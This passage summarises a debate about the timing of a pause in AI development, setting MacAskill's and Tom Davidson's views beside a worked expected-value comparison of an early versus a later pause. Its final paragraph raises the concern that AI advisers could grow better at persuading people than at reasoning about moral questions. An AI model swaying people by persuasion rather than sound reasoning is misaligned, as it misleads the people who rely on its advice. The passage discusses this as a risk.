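Nearly all of these projects need time, and a pause in AI development would provide some. In April 2026, another participant in the thread was surprised that MacAskill, who thinks people are likely to miss most of the future's value, wanted a pause only after AI reached human level. Many chances to improve the future will arise during the transition to advanced AI, some of them early, and waiting until human level to pause would mean losing some of them permanently. During an immediate pause, researchers could work out how to make AI better at philosophy, look for safe ways to build systems that are uncertain about morality and want to do what is best, and persuade companies to take an interest in them.

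Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thought a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with the problems on the participant's list. He also worried that society could pause for only a limited time, since less responsible developers might catch up. He said that a pause soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, would have achieved almost nothing useful. He called his views very tentative, and supported efforts to make a pause more achievable.

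The participant asked why there should be only one pause, since an early one could build the necessary institutions, set a precedent and lead to AI systems that made a later pause more productive. Davidson agreed this was possible, but thought an early pause might have the opposite effect if people saw nothing come of it.

Whether pausing now makes a later pause less likely matters more than the tenfold difference in their value. Suppose a pause now is worth 1 unit and a pause in two years is worth 10. Pausing now is then worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than ten percentage points. If society can manage only one pause, pausing now is worthwhile only if the later one would otherwise have had less than a 10% chance of happening.

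Davidson also suggested that slowing down might be better than stopping, if both caused the same total delay. Developers could keep correcting alignment problems as they appeared and build systems that were better at philosophy. But his preference for waiting assumes that more capable systems will help with moral and strategic questions. If training improves their ability to persuade people faster than their ability to reason about such questions, as the participant feared, the AI advisers available at the start of a pause in two years could make those questions harder to answer.
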